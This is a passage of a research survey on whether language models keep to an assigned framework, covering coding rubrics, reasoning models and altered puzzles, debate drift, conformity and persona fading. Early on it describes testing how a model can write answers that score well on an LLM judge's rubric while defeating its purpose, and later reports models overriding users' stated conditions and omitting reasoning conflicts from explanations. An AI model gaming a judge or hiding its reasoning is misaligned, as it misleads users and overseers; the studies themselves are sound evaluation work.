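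The same thing happens with codebooks. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, discuss one that sorts politicians' statements about European summits by who gets the credit or blame. After several rounds of training, the original coders reached an agreement of 0.78, where 1 is perfect. Independent coders using only the published codebook reached about 0.43. The original team had apparently settled on conventions that it never wrote down. A model working from the same codebook can't be expected to reproduce those conventions, so its disagreements with the original coders shouldn't all be counted as drift.

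There seems to be no published test of how well a frontier model grades by one person's unusual criteria when that person checks the results. Such a test would need to measure the model and the rubric together. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) treats each combination of the two as a separate judge, because changing the rubric in effect changes the measuring instrument. A sensible-looking rubric that asks for "helpful, factual, and clear" answers may still produce a judge that gives high marks to a fluent reply that invents a 60-day returns policy.

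Roy and colleagues evaluate rubrics by checking whether the criteria are well formed, whether different models using the same rubric give the same scores, whether the scores predict human preferences, and how easily a bad answer can get a high score. To test how easily a rubric can be exploited, one model writes an answer meant to score well on a criterion while defeating its purpose. A second model scores the answer, and a third, which doesn't see the score, decides whether the answer is an exploit. None of the six rubric sources they compared did best on every measure, and a rubric could be easy to exploit even when judges using it agreed closely.

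### Remedies with measured effects

Fuller definitions improve accuracy, as He and colleagues found, but there is little sign that they make models more likely to apply an unfamiliar meaning. When names were swapped, the score was 0.105 with short definitions and 0.081 with the richer codebook. More detail probably helps most when the expert's categories are close to the model's own.

Labelled examples help more, provided they are similar to the text being labelled. Mishra and colleagues retrieved the 8 to 20 most similar human-labelled texts and put them in the prompt. This raised Mistral's score from 0.404 to 0.551 on the manifestos and from 0.548 to 0.774 on the Pakistani reports, but made little difference for the US protests. Random examples made performance worse.

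The examples mostly gave the model the answers to similar cases, so these gains don't mean that it understood the codebook better. With the examples in place, removing the codebook barely changed the scores and sometimes improved them. A simple program that didn't use the codebook and chose the most common label among the retrieved texts achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement on the two codebooks where the examples helped.

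Examples can still help an expert with unusual standards, because they can convey an unusual meaning to the model. When the researchers moved every definition to a new name but kept the old labels on the examples, Mistral scored about 0.02 against the new codebook. After they relabelled the same examples to match the new definitions, it scored between 0.49 and 0.70. Anyone who revises a codebook should also relabel the examples, since old ones will pull the model back toward the old standard.

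Retrieving parts of the codebook itself worked less well. He and colleagues scored 0.588 when they gave their models only the passages relevant to each text, compared with 0.633 when they gave them the whole richer codebook. Telling the models to reason step by step lowered the score further, to 0.477.

Fine-tuning on human labels produces the largest gains in accuracy. In Halterman and Keith's study, it raised Mistral's score on the Pakistani reports from 0.53 to 0.82. But when Mishra and colleagues changed the definitions after fine-tuning two small models, the models kept the original labels more often than they had before fine-tuning, by 5 to 29 percentage points. In five of the six cases, they followed the new definitions less often or about as often. The models had learned how past coders labelled texts, which is the right outcome only if the standard stays the same.

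Little evidence supports the popular suggestion of having the model handle one criterion or category at a time. In preliminary experiments, Halterman and Keith asked about each category separately and found no improvement. They suspect that the model needs to see the alternatives, because a drone strike, for example, fits the definition of an assassination but has its own category in the codebook.

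Roy and colleagues compared judges that read a whole rubric and gave one verdict with judges that scored each criterion first. Across seven rubrics and three models, scoring each criterion first changed accuracy at predicting human preferences by −1.9 to +2.7 percentage points, with an average gain of about 0.3. The smallest model gained the most. Separate scores may still be useful because they let an expert see where a disagreement began.

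Editing the rubric can help too. Roy and colleagues rewrote criteria to close loopholes, for example by capping the score of answers with a certain fault, and the attack success rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%. They also raised accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6% by keeping only the criteria that tended to favour the answers people preferred. The second change would be a mistake for an expert who disagrees with most people, because it removes the criteria that make the expert's standard different.

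Tai and Li offer a more suitable procedure for such an expert. They look for categories where a model's labels often differ from the human ones, read five to ten of the affected texts, and decide whether the model, the human label or the codebook is wrong. They rewrite an entry only if the same unclear wording explains most of those cases, and then test the new version on texts they haven't used. In both codebooks they tried, the rewritten entries reduced the errors they were meant to fix. Some of the improvements carried over to a second model, while others helped only the model whose errors had prompted the rewrite.

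## Whether longer reasoning keeps a model within the framework

Developers train *reasoning models* to write out many steps before they answer. Many of these models have a *thinking mode* that users can switch on or off. Thinking could help a model stay within an assigned framework, because the model can check each step and remove those that don't fit, such as a recommendation for public spending that doesn't follow from a diagnosis of malinvestment. But each step is also another chance for the model to return to its default view.

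Whether longer reasoning keeps a model within the framework depends on whether the model corrects its slips. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 2% chance of slipping back to the default view, and that one uncorrected slip spoils the answer. Without corrections, a 10-step argument stays within the framework 82% of the time and a 50-step argument only 36% of the time. If the model catches and corrects nine slips in ten, the 50-step argument succeeds 90% of the time. However, the model has to check its steps against the framework. If it checks them against its own beliefs about recessions, it will change a faithful Austrian answer to fit the default view.

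Step-by-step reasoning lowered small models' scores when they used a codebook, but three models with reasoning turned on almost never broke Pan and colleagues' strict rule for comparing replies.

### Familiar puzzles with a changed condition

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found that long reasoning often made models worse at following an unusual condition. They had a language model write five variants of each of 220 competition maths problems. A second model and a human then discarded unsuitable variants, leaving 84. They also made 80 puzzles from ten classic ones by changing or removing a condition so that the answer became trivial.

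One of these alters Fibonacci's rabbit problem. In the original, a newborn pair of rabbits can't breed at first, but later produces a new pair every month, so the number of pairs goes 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on. The altered version adds the condition that the first pair is permanently infertile, so there is always just one pair.

A model without long reasoning got this right. A reasoning model read the condition but dismissed its literal meaning as "trivial" and decided that the rabbits must be *temporarily* infertile. In the original problem, too, rabbits can't breed at first but can later, so the model went back to the Fibonacci sequence. An equivalent in economics would be a model that reads that Austrian economists oppose stimulus, decides that they must mean only wasteful stimulus, and recommends a well-designed package.

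The rabbit answer fits a pattern that Jang and colleagues call *interpretation overload*, in which a model tries several readings of a condition instead of accepting the plain one. In a second pattern, *input distrust*, the model assumes the user made a mistake. When one prompt stated that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, the model treated this as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. In a third pattern, *partial instruction attention*, the model follows only some of the instructions, usually the latest or most prominent ones.

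The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the four models tested both with and without thinking mode. The maths columns cover the 34 problems adapted from AIME, an American competition.

| Model | Puzzles, off | Puzzles, on | Maths, off | Maths, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 | 43.4 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 | 42.7 | 20.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 | 50.7 | 46.7 |
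| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 | 52.2 | 46.1 |

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the losses. A judge model found signs that Qwen3-32B had recognised the altered condition in 84% of its puzzle answers with thinking off and 96% with thinking on. Among the answers that showed these signs, 74% were correct with thinking off and only 38% with thinking on.

Jang and colleagues also compared each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. In wrong answers, the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution grew as the reasoning went on, as one would expect if the model gradually reverts to its default.

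### Whether length is to blame

The researchers told every model to reason step by step, even with thinking mode off, so the test compares short reasoning with long reasoning. When they cut off Qwen3-32B's thinking after 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), its score on the altered AIME problems rose from 29.6% to 51.5%, but its score on the original problems fell from 72.8% to 28.7%. In contrast, raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high improved its score on the other altered maths problems from 26.5% to 38.5%.

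Scores improved somewhat when the researchers added a simple note saying that the problem contained no typing errors and that the model must follow the instructions. Three versions of this note raised Qwen3-32B's score on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to between 36% and 43%.

The maths scores are somewhat suspect, because at least two of the six sample problems in the paper have wrong answers in the answer key. One problem is to find all real numbers *x* such that (*x*² + 2*x* + 1) ÷ (*x*² − 1) = 2. The key lists 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero. For another problem, the key lists 1/36 as the smallest possible value of an expression that can equal 1/84. A model that reasoned carefully enough to avoid these mistakes would be marked wrong.

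The puzzles have problems too. In one, the task is to fit another car into a partly full garage with infinitely many spaces, and the expected answer is to use an empty space. Moving every car along by one space, the standard solution when the garage is full, also works, though it is needlessly complicated.

Other researchers got more favourable results. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) also made famous puzzles trivial, but thinking models did better on them than other models, as did newer models than older ones. All the models improved when the trivial puzzles were worded less like the originals. Nezhurina et al. (2026), in *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, likewise found that reasoning models handled variations of simple problems clearly better than ordinary models, though their scores still fluctuated strongly. Comparing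 different models gives weaker evidence about thinking than switching it on and off in one model, because the reasoning models may have been more capable overall.

The kind of task may matter more than the length of the reasoning. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that checking and revising earlier steps helped with sums in unusual number bases but hurt on factual questions. In base 7, for example, 6 + 3 is written 12, because nine is one seven and two ones. A model that first answers "9" can find its mistake by applying the rule again.

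### Riddles with the trick removed

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) compared newer models with people. In one well-known riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so the explanation is that Monday is three days after Friday.

Nine models averaged 84.9% on 30 original riddles and 50.7% on the altered versions. The 100 human participants averaged 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions. Models varied widely on the altered riddles, with Gemini 3.1 Pro scoring about 91%, GPT-5.4 44% and Claude Opus 4.6 30%. The better a model could recite a riddle from memory, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version.

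An earlier test, *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), found a similar contrast. Models were nearly perfect on 25 classic logic puzzles but did much worse than humans on 149 altered versions.

The riddles show that a familiar form can override a question's content, but they don't test longer reasoning. Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used thinking mode. But Madur (2026) notes in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* that Google doesn't let users turn off reasoning completely in Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that did best on the riddles, so it may have been reasoning before it answered. That would be mildly encouraging, but Gemini 3.1 Pro differs from the other models in many other ways. The strongest current models seem to have no published scores on these riddles.

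### Same verdict, different theory

Madur's own experiment compared five models' instant answers with their answers in thinking mode, using 100 moral scenarios such as trolley problems and pandemic triage. Each model gave a verdict and then chose the ethical theory behind it from six options, such as utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics. Madur asked each question three times in each mode and compared the most common answers.

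| Model | Verdict changed (%) | Theory changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 9 | 15 |

The theory changed 1.7 to 10 times as often as the verdict. If a model's theory determined its verdict, one might expect a change of theory to change the verdict more often. The models may instead reach a verdict in some other way and then choose a theory that fits it. The order of the questions encourages this, because a model answering instantly has to write its verdict before it names a theory.

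If so, a model told to reason as a deontologist could also keep its usual verdict and merely describe it in deontological terms. GPT-4o, told to decide a case as a legal realist, similarly used realist language to justify following precedent.

Madur didn't assign the models any theory, though, and the ratios are less reliable than they look. Gemini's ratio of 10 depends on a single changed verdict, and a second would have halved it. Even within one mode, when a model answered the same question three times, its theory varied on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios and its verdict on 0 to 7, so some of the changes in theory between modes are probably noise. Different theories also often agree on a verdict, so a model can change theories without being inconsistent.

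The amount of reasoning in thinking mode also varied widely between models. Claude averaged 33 tokens of reasoning per answer and Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639. Instant mode can still include some reasoning. Gemini's lowest setting allows a little, and *Thinking Inertia* (2026) studies models that keep thinking when told not to.

On the 21 scenarios where the models' instant verdicts differed, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of 10 with thinking on. Reasoning may therefore bring models' default views closer together, but Madur cautions that the result wouldn't be statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

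A model's conclusion can also change while its reasoning stays much the same. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave eight models documents containing false facts and found 71 cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different instructions. The written reasoning in these pairs was almost as similar as in pairs with the same answer (0.784 against 0.817, where 1 is identical). Claude listed the same three facts about the astronomer Tsutomu Seki both when it partly accepted the claim that he was a politician and when it rejected it. The similarity scores may mostly reflect the shared subject, but the Seki example shows that the facts a model lists can be a poor guide to its conclusion.

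A model's explanation to the user may also omit relevant parts of its reasoning. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) reports that Gemini and two open models often mentioned in their reasoning that a document conflicted with their prior knowledge, but left this out of the explanation they gave the user. Claude, however, mentioned the conflict more often in its explanation than in its reasoning. A model's reasoning could similarly include a departure from the Austrian framework that its answer doesn't mention.

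### Reasoning about policy and perspectives

Some evidence comes from tasks closer to reasoning within a school of thought. In *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, Yanjie He (2026) asked four models to predict the results of 40 published policy studies. One of these studies found that fining parents for collecting their children late from day care increased lateness. When the models had to predict an increase, a decrease or no change, step-by-step prompting raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points for results that matched common expectations, but by only 13.8 points for results that contradicted them. The comparison covers just 13 expected and 8 surprising results, and the models were asked to predict what actually happened rather than what a particular school would predict.

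Reasoning can also help a model answer from an assigned viewpoint if developers train it to do so. In *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2025) rewarded small models for correctly predicting how a moral perspective or a group of Americans would answer. Llama 3 8B scored 81.1% on moral perspectives when trained to reason first and 77.1% when trained to answer directly. On group opinions, it scored 72.3% with reasoning and 67.7% without. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether reasoning helps without this training, so a model whose training rewarded only correct maths might not benefit.

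There is also evidence that thinking can undo a change made by fine-tuning. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With thinking off, the model's answers to unrelated questions got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. With thinking on, they barely changed until that share reached 90%.

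Here the return to the default was welcome, but thinking might weaken fine-tuning on Austrian economics in the same way. Careful checking can't fully explain the effect, because filling the thinking stage with meaningless text seemed to produce about half of it. Kaplan tested only one small reasoning model, and safety training may be harder to displace than a view about recessions.

### From puzzles to schools of thought

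Jang and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend beyond mathematics and puzzles. A puzzle has one right answer under its stated conditions, and "permanently infertile" can't reasonably mean "temporarily infertile". A school of thought leaves more room for interpretation. Two Austrian economists might disagree about whether a central bank should ever rescue a failing bank, so a model that reaches an unexpected conclusion hasn't necessarily left the framework.

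This freedom also makes drift easier to miss. The model that changed infertile rabbits to fertile ones plainly contradicted the prompt. But if a model writes that Austrian economists oppose only wasteful stimulus, the claim can pass for a subtle reading of the school, and longer reasoning gives the model more opportunities to produce such a reading.

In other ways, puzzles probably exaggerate the problem. An altered puzzle looks like a mistake because few people ask about infertile rabbits, but a request for Austrian analysis doesn't. The familiar solution to a puzzle also has no well-known rival, while the Austrian account of recessions appears in many books and essays. Input distrust therefore seems less likely than interpretation overload to carry over to schools of thought.

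Nobody appears to have assigned a model a heterodox school and compared its conclusions with thinking off and on. The comparison would need a separate default answer for each mode, because thinking can change how a model reads a question even when no framework is assigned. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) found that thinking made models read "some" and "or" more literally. A model that ordinarily takes "some banks failed" to mean that others survived might, after thinking, allow that all of them failed.

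## Debates and long conversations

In a debate or long conversation, a model has to stay within its framework across many replies while its prompt fills with other speakers' text. Both its default view and the other speakers' opinions can draw it away from the framework. These two influences are easy to confuse because, in most of the experiments, every speaker is a copy of the same model.

### Partisans who move toward the default

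Later studies of partisan debate build on an experiment in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates* (Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave copies of a model, which they call *agents*, the backstories of 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats. The agents debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration, the subjects that most divided the two parties in a 2023 survey. Before the debate and after every round, each agent rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10. Agents could not see each other's ratings or their own earlier ones.

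A third agent had a single instruction, "You are an American". Its ratings represented the model's default view and hardly changed during the debates. The partisan agents moved toward it, mostly in the first round. The default agent sided with the Democrat on every subject except illegal immigration, so the Republican agent made most of the concessions.

The partisan agents moved toward the default even when the default agent took no part. Republican agents did so even when they debated only each other, so compromise with Democrats can't explain that shift. Democrat agents debating other Democrats showed a similar pattern. People tend to do the opposite. Taubenfeld and colleagues cite an English study in which groups of like-minded voters became more polarised after discussing government policy.

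The researchers then changed the model's default view to see whether the agents' positions would shift with it. They had a Republican agent answer 100 political questions 20 times each and fine-tuned Mistral 7B on the 2,000 answers. When they reran the debates with the original backstories, all the agents took more Republican positions. Fine-tuning on a Democrat agent's answers had the opposite effect.

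This is good evidence that the default view affects a model's answers in an assigned role. It is weaker evidence about debate itself, because all the agents' ratings on climate change were lower than in the same debate before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have changed the agents' starting positions as much as how the debate moved them. The heaviest fine-tuning lowered the default agent's rating of racism from 8.4 to 1.9, but also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 59.0% to 48.6%. Adding a stage that trained the model to prefer Republican answers to Democrat ones lowered the rating to 0.4, with a test score of 57.0%.

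In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) ran similar debates with five somewhat newer models, including GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek R1. A separate model rated each statement, so the results didn't depend on agents describing their own attitudes. Republican agents again moved toward the neutral agent, while Democrat and neutral agents mostly stayed where they were.

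Two agents from the same party still didn't become more extreme when they debated alone. In Republican pairs, one agent typically dropped its persona and argued the other side. It may have done so because a debate needs an opponent. But Taubenfeld and colleagues had found no significant difference when they called the exchange a "conversation" instead of a "debate", which counts against this explanation for their agents. Agents evidently don't always drift back to the default view, though. When Bandaru and colleagues added a neutral agent for the partisans to persuade, some same-party pairs did become more extreme, Republicans on illegal immigration and Democrats on gun violence and abortion.

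### Truth or bias

In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave ten GPT-3.5 agents different personas and starting opinions on questions with a known answer, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy. At each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet, another reacted to it, and a classifier scored the reaction from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The agents tended to converge on the scientific consensus whatever their personas.

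The agents stopped converging when the researchers prompted them to show confirmation bias. The strongest prompt told each agent that it would "completely dismiss information that contradicts your beliefs". With false claims such as the conspiracy theory, this raised the standard deviation of the final opinions from 0.60 to 1.24, not far below the starting value of 1.49. An instruction about how to treat opposing evidence may help a model keep an assigned opinion. But this instruction also makes the model dogmatic, and most Austrian economists would not describe themselves as dismissing all contrary data.

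Chuang and colleagues concluded that the agents have an inherent bias toward accurate information. Taubenfeld and colleagues argued instead that agents move toward the model's default view, whether or not it is accurate. Their agents also moved toward the default on subjective questions, and after the Republican fine-tuning they moved away from the scientific view of climate change. Unlike a pull toward the truth, which would correct only a minority school's mistakes, a pull toward the default would also remove whatever the school gets right.

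Questions with a well-known answer can't show whether models drift toward the truth or toward their default view, because the two are usually the same. Even so, Chuang and colleagues' results show more than a pull toward the truth. Without the confirmation-bias prompt, the average final opinion was −1.33 on false claims but only 0.52 on true ones. These averages fit a shift of about 0.9 points toward the truth plus a shift of about 0.4 points toward rejecting any claim. The prompts introduced every claim with "Theory XYZ claims", which may have encouraged doubt.

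The evidence from questions without a correct answer favours Taubenfeld and colleagues. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) had 20 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents discuss subjects such as bitcoin, veganism and the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo for 80 rounds. The agents usually reached a consensus, but it had little to do with their starting opinions. A standard model that averages those opinions was no better than guessing at predicting whether agents would end up for, neutral or against, with 32% of its predictions correct. The agents leaned against bitcoin and in favour of veganism, and groups could end up with these views even when a large majority began with the opposite one.

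### A hidden anchor

Mathematical models of opinion can describe this process more exactly. In the simplest, the DeGroot model, each person repeatedly moves toward the average of other people's opinions. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen added stubbornness by also pulling each person back to their starting opinion:

xᵢ(k+1) = λ[xᵢ(k) + ε Σⱼ(xⱼ(k) − xᵢ(k))] + (1 − λ)xᵢ(0)

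Here xᵢ(k) is person *i*'s opinion after *k* rounds, and the sum covers everyone whose opinion person *i* hears. The constant ε sets how far people move toward others in one round, and λ sets how open they are to influence, from 0 (they never move) to 1 (they have no stubbornness).

Each new opinion is a weighted average of current and starting opinions, so no opinion can leave the group's starting range. Two agents that both begin at 2 will stay at 2. The model therefore can't explain why two Republican agents would both become more moderate.

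Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, allow the stubbornness to pull toward something other than the starting opinion:

xᵢ(k+1) = xᵢ(k) − α Σⱼ(xᵢ(k) − xⱼ(k)) − βᵢ(xᵢ(k) − bᵢ)

The new term bᵢ is the agent's *anchor*, an opinion that never appears in the conversation and has to be estimated from how the agent's answers change. The constant α is the strength of the other agents' influence, and βᵢ is the strength of the anchor's influence. If the anchor equals the starting opinion, the agent behaves as Friedkin and Johnsen's model predicts.

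Suppose a prompt assigns two agents position 2 on a ten-point scale, but both have an anchor of 7. Let βᵢ be 0.5, so each new opinion is the average of the current opinion and the anchor. The agents agree with each other, so the term for other agents' influence is zero. After one round both are at 2 + 0.5 × (7 − 2) = 4.5. They then move to 5.75, 6.375 and closer to 7 with each round. If 7 is also the default view, the adherence score falls from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, although neither agent has received an argument against its assigned position.

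The equation fits the same-party debates well, but Pokharel and Dantu tested it on a different task, in which groups of three agents ranked possible diagnoses for a set of symptoms over five rounds. Each agent started from its own first answer rather than an assigned opinion. In one group, the probability that the agents gave to COVID, the correct diagnosis, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, above any agent's starting value.

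For Llama 3.1 70B, the anchor equation predicted changes in new runs much better than the older equations did (an average R² of 0.44 against about 0.05). But it did no better on average for Qwen3-32B, and it did far worse for gpt-oss-20b (−0.94 against about 0.13). The growing confidence also has a simpler explanation. Three doctors who independently suspect COVID have good reason to become more confident when they hear each other's opinions. Copies of one model have less reason to, since they probably share the same mistakes, but they may still become more confident.

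Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that they inferred the anchors from the models' answers, not from their internals. The anchors were also often wrong. Llama's groups settled on the right diagnosis in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the other models.

### Default view or conformity

The anchor equation suggests a way to distinguish the pull of the default from conformity. When agents influence each other equally, conformity brings their opinions together without changing the average, so a change in the average must come from something else. Suppose one agent starts at 2 and another at 9, and each moves a quarter of the way toward the other. They reach 3.75 and 7.25, and their average is still 5.5. If both also have the anchor of 7 from the earlier example, they both move to 6.25, so the average rises.

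A more direct test is to hide the other agents' messages. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, did this with a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. Shao took 100 recorded human discussions and gave each agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash in chat or reasoning mode, the answer that one participant had chosen before the discussion. For the 45 discussions in which every participant spoke, 51.1% of the human groups ended unanimous, compared with 85.2% of the agent groups in chat mode and 95.6% in reasoning mode.

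The next table shows the percentage of all 100 groups that ended unanimous, first with messages hidden and then with messages visible. Each run lasted a fixed number of rounds, even if the agents agreed earlier.

| Mode | Messages hidden | Messages visible |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 31.0 | 87.0 |
| Reasoning | 91.0 | 100.0 |

Most of the agreement in chat mode depended on seeing the other agents' messages, which points to conformity. The reasoning agents mostly reached the same answer separately, by solving the puzzle and abandoning the answer they had been given. In the main experiment, 34.6% of chat agents kept their assigned answer, compared with 17.1% of reasoning agents. Changing an answer during a discussion is not always a failure, since people do it too, but this doesn't apply to reasoning agents that can't see any messages.

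With messages hidden, every unanimous reasoning group was right, so this looks like a pull toward the correct answer. Shao then replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern". The reasoning groups were still unanimous 98.7% of the time, but 74.0% of all groups now agreed on a wrong answer, so agreement evidently didn't depend on the answer being correct. Shao didn't repeat the hidden-message test with these cards, so it is unclear whether the agents made the same mistake separately or copied it from one another.

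Telling agents to stay in their roles reduced unanimity in chat mode from 98.7% to 81.7%, but repeating the assigned belief on every turn didn't reduce it further. Shao also used agents to replay five classroom discussions about the ethics of using AI in hiring, and the agents held to their assigned opinions more firmly than the students had. Twenty students are too few to establish anything, but models may drift less on questions where they have no strong default answer.

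Conformity can also pull a model away from its default view. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked questions with an unstated middle step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. After an agent answered correctly on its own, three scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B switched to the wrong answer 90% of the time, Qwen3.6-27B 39%, Gemma 4 E4B 25% and Qwen3.5-4B 8%.

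The researchers then looked for the middle step, Spain in this example, inside the agents that had given in. They used the *Jacobian lens*, a technique for estimating which words a model's activations are preparing it to produce. In Qwen3.5-4B, the middle step was among the top 100 candidates 85 percentage points more often than an unrelated name was. The gap was 24 points in Gemma, 22 in the larger Qwen model and only 3 in Llama, though Llama's rose to 25 when the researchers hid the agent's earlier answer from it. Strengthening the signal for the middle step sometimes restored the original answer in the two Qwen models, but not in Gemma or Llama.

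Ni and Zou caution that a model can represent a premise without believing it. For example, it might compute "Spain" only because the question calls for it. But some agents that join a majority clearly still compute the premise of the answer they gave up, so counting votes at the end of a debate can overstate how much the agents agree.

Whether an agent can see its earlier answers also affects how often it gives in. Qwen3.5-4B gave in 89% of the time when the researchers hid its first answer, compared with 8% when they didn't. Two other models also gave in more often when their first answer was hidden, while Llama gave in less. For most models, keeping earlier Austrian answers visible could therefore help an Austrian agent resist three Keynesians.

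### Instructions that fade

Models lose their assigned character over time even in an ordinary conversation, where there is no majority to join. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) told models to play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who describes a school day to a friend. The models were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each conversation had 28 turns, half of them by the student. After every four turns, four models rated the student's symptoms in those turns on a standard clinical scale from 0 to 54.

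Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6. The researchers also tried three kinds of reminder, each shown to the model only for its next reply.

| Reminder | Score at turn 4 | Score at turn 28 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| Two sentences telling the model to remember its persona | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| The whole persona description again | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| New instructions about the behaviours that had drifted | 26.6 | 18.9 |

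The first two kinds of reminder came on a fixed schedule, and giving reminders only after the scores showed drift worked no better overall. The last kind did much better, but the model that wrote those instructions could see the student's ratings on the same 18 symptoms that determined the final score, so it was partly tailoring the instructions to that score.

Some of the decline may also be natural, since the raters saw only the latest four turns and a real student might mention fewer symptoms after telling the main stories of the day. ADHD is also a pattern of behaviour rather than a set of premises to reason from. Still, this is the best evidence that current models lose an assigned character within a fairly short conversation, and that repeating the original prompt only slows the loss.

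According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), researchers had already found significant drift within eight rounds when two copies of Llama 2 70B talked to each other. One proposed explanation is that a model's attention is spread over more text as the conversation grows, so the opening instructions have less influence. Chu and colleagues likewise report that their models' answers became more generic as the dialogue grew, and attribute this to a preference for recent text. Lu and colleagues found that models can also drift away from their default, the Assistant character, in therapy and philosophy conversations.

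Sometimes the model no longer has the instruction. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes agent software that fails to restore the system prompt when a user resumes a session. The earlier conversation still shows the persona, but without the system prompt the model continues it less reliably. A user who returns to a long project might mistake this software fault for gradual drift.

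### When reading changes the default view

Long contexts can also change the answers of a model that has no assigned framework. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, questioned models before and after various activities. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude Sonnet 4 had changed 24.9%. These rates would probably be lower on ordinary questions, because the researchers chose subjects on which models often disagree.

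Reading had a smaller effect. The researchers gave models up to 80,000 words by conservative or progressive authors and then asked about political issues such as gun control. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. The changes were generally toward the politics of the text rather than the model's default view. Web research changed stated positions less, perhaps because research agents keep only short excerpts and summaries of what they find.

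A text's specific arguments may matter less than its overall tone. In a smaller test, Geng and colleagues removed the 200 sentences most relevant to each question from the conservative texts, and Grok 4's answers shifted just as often as with the full texts. Geng says in AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) that more capable models often shift more, which may mean they absorb more of what they read.

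A model's stated position can also differ from its behaviour. After debating, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 24.9% of its stated positions but 40.0% of its choices in practical tasks. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work in which models described their personas consistently when asked, even as their behaviour in conversation drifted. An agent told to reason as an Austrian economist might therefore still describe itself as one while recommending a stimulus package.

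If an instruction loses influence as the surrounding text gains it, the content of a long conversation should matter as much as its length. Reading eighty thousand words of Hayek might keep a model within the Austrian school better than a few reminders would, while reading as many words of Keynesian policy papers might pull it away. Geng and colleagues didn't assign their models a framework, so they tested the influence of the text but not whether an instruction fades.

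## Training a framework into the model

An instruction at the start of a long conversation can lose influence as other text accumulates. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because it stores the framework in the model's weights. The kind of training determines whether the model then reasons from the framework or only sounds as if it does.

### Historical characters with outdated beliefs

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compared prompting with several kinds of training. Models played 15 characters, ten of them historical figures such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and the rest general types such as a Victorian spiritualist. Historical characters are useful because they would sincerely have held some beliefs that a modern model has learned are false. The statements fall into four classes, shown here with examples for Darwin in 1882.

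| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | The aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

Nineteenth-century physicists thought that a substance called the aether filled space and carried light waves. Claims like this, which the character would accept but which are false, are the important ones because the assigned framework and the default view lead to different answers.

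The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers created each character with a system prompt, up to 32 biographical questions and answers that never named the person, or fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character. They also used a more elaborate method called Open Character Training.

A judge model gave the fine-tuned models' answers to open-ended questions an average of 86.8 out of 100 for being in character, compared with 59.0 for the system prompt. The biographical examples were less effective. Even with 32 of them, the model took on the right identity only 50.4% of the time, and it never did so for some obscure characters. The results for these in-context examples therefore partly reflect models that hadn't adopted the character.

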